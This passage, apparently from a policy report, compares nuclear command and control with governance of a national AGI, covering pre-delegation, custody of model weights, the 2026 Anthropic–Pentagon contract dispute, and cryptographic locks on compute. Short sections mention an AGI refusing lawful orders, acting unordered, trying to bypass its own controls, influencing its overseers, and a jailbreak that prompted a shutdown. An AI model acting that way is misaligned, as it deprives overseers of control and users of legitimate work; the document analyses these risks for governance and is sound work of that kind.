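Arceneaux argues that giving commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes an unintended nuclear war more likely. Once crews have assembled and unlocked weapons, an accident is more likely, and so is someone firing without permission. Political leaders also have less control over events, which makes it harder to calm the crisis. And an opponent may mistake the preparations for the start of an attack.

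He applies this to the war in Ukraine. Suppose Ukrainian or NATO forces came close to something Russia had said it would use nuclear weapons to protect, such as territory it had annexed. Russia might start moving warheads to its bases before those forces reached it. If Western intelligence saw this, officials might want to destroy the warheads before Russia could use them. Russian commanders who expected such a strike would then have a reason to use the warheads before they lost them. A nuclear war could start this way even if neither side had wanted one at the beginning.

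Arceneaux prefers assertive control for this reason, but admits that it could leave a state unable to answer a first strike. Bracken (2019), in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, takes that problem more seriously. He argues that if killing the leadership could paralyse or delay retaliation, an enemy might be tempted to attack. Pre-delegation removes that temptation by making retaliation certain. It also settles who is in charge after an attack. Otherwise each surviving unit with a working radio might act independently, and nobody could negotiate an end to the war.

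The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the authority to use nuclear weapons is separate from the ability to use them. Bracken's argument requires someone outside the capital to have the authority and the codes, but it does not require a state to give field commanders unlocked weapons as soon as a crisis begins. A standing instruction to a few senior officers, valid only after a confirmed nuclear attack, would avoid most of the visible preparations that worry Arceneaux. The third case in Bundy's summary came close to this. The fourth is much harder to justify as protection against decapitation, because it let a commander start using nuclear weapons to save his own forces.

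Such a narrow instruction suits a country whose weapons can survive an attack. A British submarine commander can spend hours checking whether the government still exists. North Korea's leaders have less reason to expect their missiles to last that long. A law they passed in September 2022 provides for an immediate, automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers their command system. The threat may discourage an attempt to kill Kim Jong Un, but with this law in place, a conventional strike on a headquarters, or a false report of one, could start a nuclear war.

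## Does a national AGI face the same dilemma?

Feaver and Geers studied Eisenhower's instructions to work out whether American commanders should also have advance permission to respond to cyberattacks. To do that, they had to determine when the always/never dilemma applies to a technology, and the same question comes first for AGI.

### From nuclear war to cyber conflict

Like nuclear attacks, cyberattacks are fast, easily surprise the victim, and take specialist knowledge to respond to. An attacker may need months to prepare, but the attack can do its damage before a commander has gathered any evidence. If only the top leaders could authorise a response, the attack would be over, or would have changed form, by the time they understood it. Feaver and Geers therefore thought that even pre-delegation might be too slow, and that defenders might need systems that respond automatically.

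They still didn't think the dilemma applied in the same way, partly because cyberattacks are harder to attribute. It is usually clear which country fired a ballistic missile, but investigators often trace a cyberattack to a hacked and abandoned computer and then lose the trail. In 2008 someone got malicious code into the networks of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The Pentagon suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not say for certain which one. It banned flash drives around the world, which it could do without knowing who was responsible.

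The other reason was that cyberattacks did less harm than nuclear weapons would. Their effects are often temporary, and Americans put up with small attacks every day, whereas the United States has prepared for nuclear war for decades but has not fought one since 1945. In 2017, Feaver and Geers concluded that cyberattacks did not threaten the country's existence, "at least not yet", and so did not create the dilemma.

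They favoured giving commanders advance authority for defence only. Commanders could block and remove malicious code without knowing who had sent it, but would need to identify the attacker reliably before any serious retaliation. Disabling the attacking computer was a last resort, partly because a hospital might depend on it. But they expected this authority to spread beyond defence, as it had with nuclear weapons, because a mistake would seem less dangerous.

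### When the dilemma binds

Feaver and Geers state that without an existential threat, there is no dilemma. They also hold that cyber commanders can have looser rules because their weapons are less dangerous. Together, these points imply that the dilemma arises only where failing to act and acting wrongly would both be catastrophic.

A government should let many people act when only a failure to act would be catastrophic. Anyone can call the fire brigade, because a false alarm does little harm compared with a burning house. But if the only catastrophic risk is wrongful use, the government should lock the capability away. The last known stocks of smallpox virus are kept in two laboratories, and nobody needs access to them within minutes.

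A rough sum makes the test more exact. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of wrongful use by *w*, but makes a valid order more likely to fail by *f*. Let *q* be the chance that the state needs to give such an order that year, *W* the harm from a wrongful use, and *F* the harm from a failure. The safeguard is worth having if

*w* × *W* > *q* × *f* × *F*.

In the invented example used earlier for the two-person rule, a second person lowered the chance of wrongful use by about 0.001 and raised the chance of failure by about 0.01. If a country had a 1 per cent chance of needing its nuclear weapons in a given year, the second person would be worth having unless a failure was more than ten times as harmful as a wrongful use. (This ignores deterrence. An arsenal that looks unreliable might invite an attack, which would raise *q*.)

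A state would probably need its AGI every day, so *q* would be close to 1. The same safeguard would then be worth having only if a wrongful use were more than ten times as harmful as a failure. This condition is much harder to meet, but a failure may also be much less harmful, depending on the task and how long the AGI is unavailable.

### An hour, a week or a year without the AGI

Most of an AGI's work could wait an hour. The main exception is cyber defence. If a rival's AI were finding and exploiting flaws faster than people could repair them, a country without an equally fast defender might lose its power grid or its military networks within an hour. But Feaver and Geers point out that system administrators can already block malicious traffic on their own networks without asking anyone. A state could give a defensive copy of the AGI the same kind of standing permission, so that it could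 act without waiting for the president. Officials would need to review the permission often because, as Feaver and Geers warn, rules for fast-moving technology can soon become outdated.

Losing an AGI for a week would matter much more, at least in wartime. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Anthropic's model Claude helped to sift intelligence and flag possible targets. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), American forces used the company's tools in a major attack within hours of President Trump declaring that the government would stop using them. This is good evidence that the military could not remove the tools overnight, though the attack might well have gone ahead without them.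 Armed forces that had reorganised their planning and supply around an AGI would presumably find a week without it far harder.

Losing the use of an AGI for a year might be decisive if a rival's AGI spent that year improving itself. Sabotage, an attack on the data centres, or the loss of the only keys to the encrypted weights is more likely to cause such a loss than an approval procedure, since none takes a year. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening each other's critical AI infrastructure. States that adopted this policy would have to plan for losing an AGI in the middle of a crisis. Spare data centres would help with this, but giving orders faster would not.

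Outside cyber defence, very few decisions about a national AGI are as urgent as answering a missile attack, for which a president has fifteen minutes. A state needs its AGI to survive and keep working for months, but the state usually has some time to decide what the AGI should do.

### What one wrongful use could do

The harm from a single wrongful use also varies, from a bad translation to a war. The table gives rough judgements for five kinds of task.

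| Task | Cost of an hour's delay | Harm from one wrongful use | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine analysis and drafting | Small | Usually correctable | Ordinary supervision is enough |
| Blocking an attack on the state's own networks | Possibly severe | Usually limited to services that go down | Give permission in advance |
| Attacking a rival's computers or AI | Small in peacetime, possibly severe in war | Could start or widen a war | The dilemma binds in a crisis |
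| Answering requests with a guardrail-free model | Small | Could include help with a biological weapon | Restrict tightly |
| Training the successor or changing the standing rules | Small | Could be permanent if nobody notices | Restrict tightly |

By this reasoning, the full dilemma applies to fairly few tasks, mainly offensive operations during a crisis. Even for these, speed may matter less than it seems. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, pointed out in 2010 that a president could order a factory bombed at any time, but that a sophisticated cyberattack takes months or years to prepare. That leaves time for several people to review the plan before it is needed. An AGI might shorten the preparation to days, which would weaken this argument.

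The harm from an attack on a rival's AI is especially hard to predict. If the data centre running the AI also processed warning data for nuclear forces, the rival's leaders might take the attack as preparation for a first strike. The American official who approved the attack might not know what else the data centre was used for.

### Differences between an AGI and a warhead

Scholars have often looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI, but rarely to the history of command and control. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Permissive action links for AI come up only in passing, in a discussion of whether rival states could share safety technology. The search method may partly explain the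 gap, since the search terms Hatz gives as examples include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about command.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows what is likely to fail, and leads people to consider bolder policies. The always/never dilemma is useful as a concept. Copying a particular device or procedure is harder to justify, because a coded lock or a launch crew works only if the thing it controls behaves enough like a warhead.

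A roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks came to a similar view in Washington on 10 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the discussion and calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". Much of the discussion concerned AI inside nuclear systems, but participants also compared the technologies themselves. Governments built nuclear weapons and kept control of them, while private companies build most AI. People understand fairly well what a nuclear weapon does, but the risks from AI are uncertain and still changing. A national AGI project would reduce the first difference because the state would be the builder. The uncertainty would remain, so officials might disagree about whether a given task was dangerous enough for the dilemma to apply.

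Frequency of use may be the most important difference, because a national AGI might do ten million tasks a day. Weapons designers set a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident would cause a nuclear detonation. If the AGI's tasks went catastrophically wrong at that rate, there would be ten catastrophes a day. To keep the rate to one a century, no more than one task in 365 billion could go that badly wrong. People could not check every task either. If two people spent a minute each on every task, the state would need about 42,000 checkers working eight-hour days.

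Copying also changes both sides of the dilemma, because it makes theft of the weights harder to notice but makes it cheap to protect them from destruction. A state could store encrypted copies in twenty places for almost nothing, without anything like the airborne alert. However, each extra copy gives a thief another chance, and the copies are useless without enough computers to run them. A state could not easily keep a spare set of data centres. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

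Unlike a bomb, an AGI can refuse an order. A refusal might stop a crime, or it might leave a country undefended because the model had misread a lawful request. An AGI might also do something harmful that nobody had ordered, which is a way for "never" to fail that has no nuclear equivalent. It might try to bypass its own controls, a problem the engineers who designed permissive action links never had to worry about.

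A misbehaving AGI could also affect the people who supervise it. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar who wrote a background paper for the roundtable, thinks AI projects in sensitive settings should learn from the Personnel Reliability Program, which the military uses to screen people who work with nuclear weapons. But Panda also mentions reported cases in which people's behaviour changed after they interacted with AI systems. Missile officers face no such risk from their weapons, whereas an AGI project would have to keep checking whether the system was influencing the staff who guarded it.

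Finally, firing a nuclear weapon is an act that everyone recognises. Designers could put a lock in the arming circuit because every detonation had to pass through it. An AGI has no equivalent point, and it might receive a dangerous project as a hundred harmless-looking requests. A tool can also take on more serious work without anyone deciding that it should, which the Federation of American Scientists calls "function creep". One of the organisation's own policy options, which the participants did not necessarily endorse, is for agencies to require a new review, new tests and fresh permission before a tool meant for support takes on a role in decisions. This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing that the tool's role has changed.

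### The Chinese ship

An incident made public in September 2026 looks like an example of this problem. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it.

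An analyst who prepared the report with AI's help had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's story and attributes it to four anonymous sources. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* repeats the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

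All these accounts depend on CNN, so they amount to one report. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still called the incident "as-yet independently unverified" on 2 October. Its headline also misdates the incident, which took place in the spring and was reported in September.

It is unclear how much of the mistake was the chatbot's. The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to the analyst. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter article that retells CNN's story, attributes it to the chatbot, which supposedly combined public shipping data with secret intelligence and reached a false conclusion. In this version, the analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a finished intelligence report. The newsletter is a weak source, but if the analyst did this, officers might have trusted the claim partly because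 it looked as if experts had already checked it.

AI may not be the main cause of a military error, even when it seems the obvious one. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an investigation into a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school. The military was using AI on a large scale to select targets, but the main failures investigators found were a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information.

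If CNN's account is right, the ship incident was a failure by a person and a chatbot together, and it nearly led to a properly authorised mistake. No coded lock would have prevented it, since everyone involved had permission to do what they were doing. The operation stopped because someone checked the evidence in time. The analysis was fairly ordinary until its conclusion reached people who could send armed forces to a Chinese ship, so a rule based only on the type of task might have classed it as low risk.

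### Misuse from the top

The strongest objection to the nuclear model is that its coded locks, paired officers and screening programmes protect against subordinates and outsiders, but the president can still order an attack alone. Much of the fear about a national AGI is about the people who would be giving the orders.

A nuclear arsenal is not much use for ruling one's own country, because no president could use it to silence a court or a newspaper. But an AGI could read the messages of every critic, prepare charges against them and do much of the work of officials who might have refused. In the worst case, it could help with a coup. Today, a leader who wants to do such things needs many people to cooperate, and some of them will resign, leak or work slowly.

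Austin Long, a nuclear scholar at MIT who also wrote for the roundtable, describes a similar temptation in nuclear command. A state with a clear line of succession and trust between its politicians and officers can delegate authority to people. The Soviet Union had neither, and built Perimeter, which Long calls "an algorithmic form of pre-delegation". Long suggests that a leader in the same position might now want an AI that imitates the leader's own decisions, partly because the leader would not have to trust anyone else.

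Copying nuclear command could therefore make misuse easier. If the president held the only codes to an AGI, they would keep out thieves and rogue engineers, but also any official who wanted to stop an illegal order. Feaver's third demand, strict civilian control, doesn't solve this because it puts officers under elected leaders without protecting anyone from those leaders. Feaver and Geers saw a related problem in cyber conflict, where military and civilian networks overlap so much that a military operation can easily threaten citizens' privacy.

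One reply is that the same methods, such as locks, could restrain a president as well as low-ranking soldiers. A state could require a code from a court or from Congress before anyone used a guardrail-free model, or could put the weights in the custody of an agency that the president did not control. The main argument for presidential sole authority is lack of time, which would be a much weaker argument here because most AGI tasks useful for seizing power could wait a day. Delay can even help in a crisis. One speaker at the roundtable argued that slow human communication gives rival governments a chance to calm down.

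This reply is right about the devices, but the American nuclear record has no example of a lock that the president could not order someone to open. The closest example was the Atomic Energy Commission's custody of the bombs, which the law let Truman override. A second keyholder would not be much of an obstacle either if the president could dismiss them or if the president's guards protected their building.

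It is also harder to agree on what counts as wrongful use when the order comes from the top. Nobody disputes that a missile officer who turns a key without an order has acted without authority. But if a president tells an AGI to investigate a group of opponents, the president's supporters may see a lawful inquiry and everyone else may see an abuse of power. A body that could block the request might protect the country from a would-be dictator, or it might stop a lawful government from governing.

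## Who should hold the most capable AI models: companies, a civilian agency or the military?

A court or an agency that wanted to block a president's order to an AGI would need something to withhold, and the obvious candidates are the weights and the machines that run them. In the United States, private companies hold the weights of the most capable models, and those companies or their cloud providers own most of the machines. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian alternative for nuclear weapons until the armed forces took them over. For an AGI, the choice of holder would divide the main powers roughly like this:

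| Holder | Weights | Data centres | Right to set instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Companies keep the originals and sell copies or remote access | Companies or cloud providers own them | The company writes the standing rules, and the government gives daily orders within a contract |
| Civilian agency | The agency controls every copy | The agency owns the sites, and contractors probably run them | The agency writes the standing rules, and the armed forces ask it for work |
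| Military | The armed forces keep copies on their own networks | Military sites or classified clouds | Commanders set the rules and the daily orders, under the president |

A country could also divide these roles. For example, a company could train the model, a civilian agency could keep its weights, and the armed forces could use it over a secure network without holding a copy.

### Two plans for a national project

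Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government project in 2024, in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, soon after OpenAI dismissed him as a researcher. He predicted that the United States would have such a project in some form by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect the model weights from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should hold that much military power. He made a conservative argument for trusting the state, saying that courts, checks and balances, and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas AI companies' special arrangements for governing themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested".

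He did not expect literal nationalisation. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud providers, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He conceded in a note that this would give private companies an unusually large role for such a dangerous technology, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. The government could command a project of this kind while the model weights stayed on a contractor's machines.

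Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials, but he leaves the rest of the chain of command for others to design. This is a large gap in his argument. He warns that a chief executive could overthrow the government without employees' help, since AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose AGI had replaced most officials and officers would need just as little help, and few people would be left to refuse illegal orders.

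Harris and Harris (2025) take this danger more seriously in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They worry that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, and they want checks in place well before anyone needs them. But they recognize that the checks might be weak, because secrecy keeps the group in charge small and every extra approval takes time.

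They treat the nuclear chain of command as a useful example, mainly of how to sort decisions by urgency. A few people could have narrow permission to make the fastest decisions, for instance in cyber operations, while the rest would go up to someone more accountable to voters. As evidence, they say that base commanders or similar personnel have authority to launch nuclear weapons in some contexts. But according to the declassified record, presidents gave this authority only to a few senior commanders, and it may no longer exist.

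Harris and Harris also propose that overseers talk directly to the project's researchers, because dozens of people told them that AI companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did. If tests showed that a model was very persuasive, no member of staff could question it alone. This would give the two-person rule used for nuclear missiles a new purpose, protecting staff from being persuaded by the system itself.

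Harris and Harris leave the hardest questions open:

- how many people must approve a major decision, and which decisions count as major
- who checks the people in the chain for signs of duress or foreign influence
- how to remove someone who seems compromised, without letting a compromised person misuse the procedure
- how to validate an instruction, when a nuclear crew has only a few possible actions and the user of an AI model can type anything

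They think that if one department is to oversee the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories. But most of the specialists they spoke to, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run such a project from day to day. The department would supervise the project, including its security, control of the AI and the chain of command, and the companies would build the AI as partners.

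### "All lawful uses"

In 2026 a contract dispute brought part of this question before the courts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that in lethal autonomous warfare, Claude might pick out a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack, and fire.

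In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

In always/never terms, the state wanted a model that would always work for lawful purposes, and the company wanted two uses never to happen. The state's case was partly about readiness. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. In a fast-moving attack, requiring that call would in effect give a private company a second key. Hegseth also argued that the president and the people,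 "not unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do.

Anthropic's two exclusions were meant to prevent different kinds of failure. The company worried about accidents because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets alone. On surveillance, it argued that AI could be used on Americans in ways that existing law had never anticipated. A valid order could therefore be a serious mistake, which is the kind of failure that nuclear safeguards cover least. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

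On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to deal with sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here".

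### What Anthropic could actually control

In his memorandum justifying the label, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The evidence in court contradicted this. Anthropic supplies a finished model to the department or its main contractor, and then cannot see the requests, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two exclusions, and if the Pentagon had broken them, the company might have found out only from a leak. The government later retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

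The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to Anthropic's power over training. The company trains Claude to refuse some requests, and the judges noted that such restrictions had stopped government work more than once. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version in 2025. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. But the Pentagon had reason to worry about later versions. Anthropic can't remotely patch a Claude model it has delivered, so each improvement arrives as a whole new model that the company has trained. The department tests new models before using them, but testing might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

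The state may not have needed Claude as urgently as its language implied. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If those vendors were good enough, losing Claude would be an inconvenience, and the state could accept or reject Anthropic's terms without facing the dilemma. The government's later behaviour suggests that they were not always good enough. The National Security Agency is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk, yet by June it was reportedly using Mythos, the company's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

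### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California sided with the company in an early ruling on 26 March, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, partly because the country was at war.

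The final rulings split as well. On 27 August Lin held that Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the formal designation were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had shown no reason to think the company would sabotage its own model. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions.

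The wording of the two laws explains some of the difference. The law before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, subvert or "otherwise manipulate" it. The judges also disagreed about an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. The D.C. Circuit thought this left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin pointed out that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

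Critics objected to both decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system keeps control over lawful military uses. This concern applies even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

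On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

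Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not settle who sets the limits on military AI. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its supplier, so a company can refuse to sell on the state's terms but has no right to remain a supplier on its own terms. Neither court had to decide whether the government may force a company to supply a model without restrictions, because Hegseth never carried out that threat. For now, a company's only reliable way to put pressure on the state is to withhold its next model, which works only while the state has no good substitute.

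### Who decides on release

The contract dispute was about models the government was already using, but several other events in 2026 were about who may decide that a new model is ready for anyone to use.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks companies to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to outside partners. An earlier plan set the limit at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order covers models with advanced hacking ability, which officials measure with classified tests. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds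 that companies and the government would choose the early partners together, and that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licences.

An agency inside the Pentagon decides which commercial models get special treatment. In 1946, by contrast, Congress gave civilians custody of nuclear weapons and gave officers a right to be consulted. The AI scheme is voluntary, but Mondaq expects that companies may find it nearly compulsory in practice, because refusing could damage their reputation and attract scrutiny on national security grounds. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the scheme could become the basis for much stronger federal oversight.

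Ten days later, on 12 June, the government intervened without relying on the voluntary scheme. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering Claude Fable 5, which the company had released to the public three days earlier, and the related Mythos 5. The directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

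The reason seems to have been a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, public reports suggest that Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic thought the flaw was too minor to justify such a broad restriction. The restriction was temporary, but it is still unclear who had the authority to settle the disagreement. Officials and the two companies apparently worked out a procedure as they went along.

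On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry on what it calls "super intelligence". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the announcement to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted the phrase as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. Its use is not evidence that the government has, or is building, an AI that outperforms people at everything.

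The voluntary scheme in the June order has another limit, because whoever holds a model's weights can use it long before anyone plans to release it. Suppose a company testing a new model found that it could break some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The company would choose whom to tell and when, and government access 30 days before release might come too late. It might also come too late if a company secretly used a model to break into computers or to train its successor.

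### Is custody moving by small steps again?

The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will take control in stages, first asking for information about models and data centres, then attaching conditions to the models' release, and later bringing the companies into secret defence work. The government would consider outright seizure only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. According to the Review, this "soft nationalization" has already begun. President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results, was an early step, and the voluntary access scheme came later.

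Military dependence on AI could repeat the AEC's decline in one respect. Transfers of nuclear weapons to the military created the need for more transfers, as when having casings overseas became an argument for sending the cores. Similarly, once commanders have planned an operation around a model, they have good reason to demand guaranteed access to it, and then the power to override its maker. The phrase "all lawful uses" also resembles the 1952 agreement that let the armed forces hold as many nuclear weapons as readiness required. Both limits sound firm, but the department that wants more freedom is the first to judge what they allow.

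But the steps taken in 2026 do not all point in the same direction. The exclusion of Claude was supposed to stop the military from using a capable model. The June order provided for 30 days of access, although officials had considered 90, and it ruled out using that scheme to create a licence. The 1946 Act clearly gave the president power to transfer bombs to the armed forces, but no comparable clause covers a company's model weights. So far the government has gained influence over who may use a model and when, while companies still hold the weights. With nuclear weapons, the president kept authority over their use and transferred custody to the military.

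### Could a civilian holder keep up?

The AEC never had enough custodians to stand beside thousands of weapons around the world. A civilian holder of an AGI wouldn't have this problem, because a few data centres can serve any number of users. If the armed forces wanted ten times as much work from the model, the agency would need more chips but not ten times as many custodians.

Money and skill would be harder to find. Harris and Harris cite an expectation that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That is almost a fifth of what Congress appropriates each year outside the mandatory programmes. They suggest that investors could keep paying for better models in return for a share of the profits, while the government paid for security and oversight. These investors would probably want the agency to sell access widely, which could conflict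 with its duty to restrict the model.

Early on, the AEC could argue that only its own scientists understood the bombs. A new AI agency would start without that advantage, because most of the experts work for the companies. It could hire contractors, as the AEC hired the University of California to run Los Alamos, but then the contractors' staff would handle the model weights every day. The Cairo Review describes a similar problem in China, where the state could easily take over an AI laboratory but might drive away the researchers who made it worth having. This problem counts against military custody at least as much as against a civilian agency.

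A civilian agency may also lack the will to resist the military. The AEC had stopped resisting the armed forces by the late 1950s, and lack of staff was only part of the reason. The Department of Energy would be an odd choice for this role because it designs and builds the military's nuclear warheads. The president can also fire its secretary. A civilian agency might well protect the weights from thieves and keep generals from acting alone, but do almost nothing to restrain the president.

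### Custody and remote use

Much of the military's use of an AGI would not require possessing it, because an analyst can query a model in another state over a network. But the events of 2026 suggest that custody matters no less than it did for bombs. In June Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 for all its customers because they reached the model through systems the company could switch off. It could not have done this to the version of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic's commercial service can also detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in, whereas the monitor on the military version only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

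A holder keeps a good deal of use control by providing remote access to a model, but loses most of it by delivering a copy. Possession may also be divided, since a company's model often runs on a cloud provider's machines. If the provider can cut off the service, it has a veto that the company's contract with the state might not mention.

Remote access is weaker on the "always" requirement, because an enemy could cut the cable or bomb the data centre, and a cautious host might suspend the service when it is most needed. The armed forces would reasonably want their own copies for tasks that can't wait, such as defending their networks. They have a weaker claim to a local copy for mass surveillance or for training a successor, because a day's delay would do little harm. A state could give the military narrow models for urgent work and keep the most capable one behind a remote service, although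 each copy it handed over would give thieves another target.

Secrecy is the best reason to prefer a civilian agency to a company as the host. The Pentagon has good reason to keep war plans from a private supplier, so Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or tell whether it respected the two exclusions. An agency with cleared staff could read the requests and refuse some of them. That would be a check on a general or an intelligence chief who misused the model, but the staff would need some protection from dismissal before they could safely refuse the president.

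## Can a technical lock control the use of an AI model?

A rule that several people must approve an order is much easier to enforce if the machines won't run without their approval. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) suggested such a lock for the largest training runs and gave permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent. Regulators, auditors or an international body would cast digital "votes" and "vetoes", and AI chips would start work only after every required party had signed for it. The paper called the idea speculative and said it might be justified only in extreme scenarios.

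The description of permissive action links (PALs) as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon conflates two safeguards. One person with the right code can open a PAL, and separate procedures require a second person to be involved. The closest nuclear precedent for a lock that itself requires two people is the older combination lock, whose code could be split between them.

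The difference matters because the AI proposal would make the lock itself require several people, so one person with every password in the building still couldn't start a run.

### Splitting a key among five people

Cryptographers use threshold schemes to split control among several people. With five people, for example, a scheme can let any three of them act together but leave any two with nothing useful. This is better than giving each person a fifth of a password, because all five would then have to turn up, and four of them together could probably guess the missing piece.

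One such scheme, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on school algebra. Three points determine a quadratic curve, but two points don't. Suppose the secret key is 7. A trusted machine picks a random curve that equals 7 when *x* = 0, such as

*y* = *x*² + 2*x* + 7,

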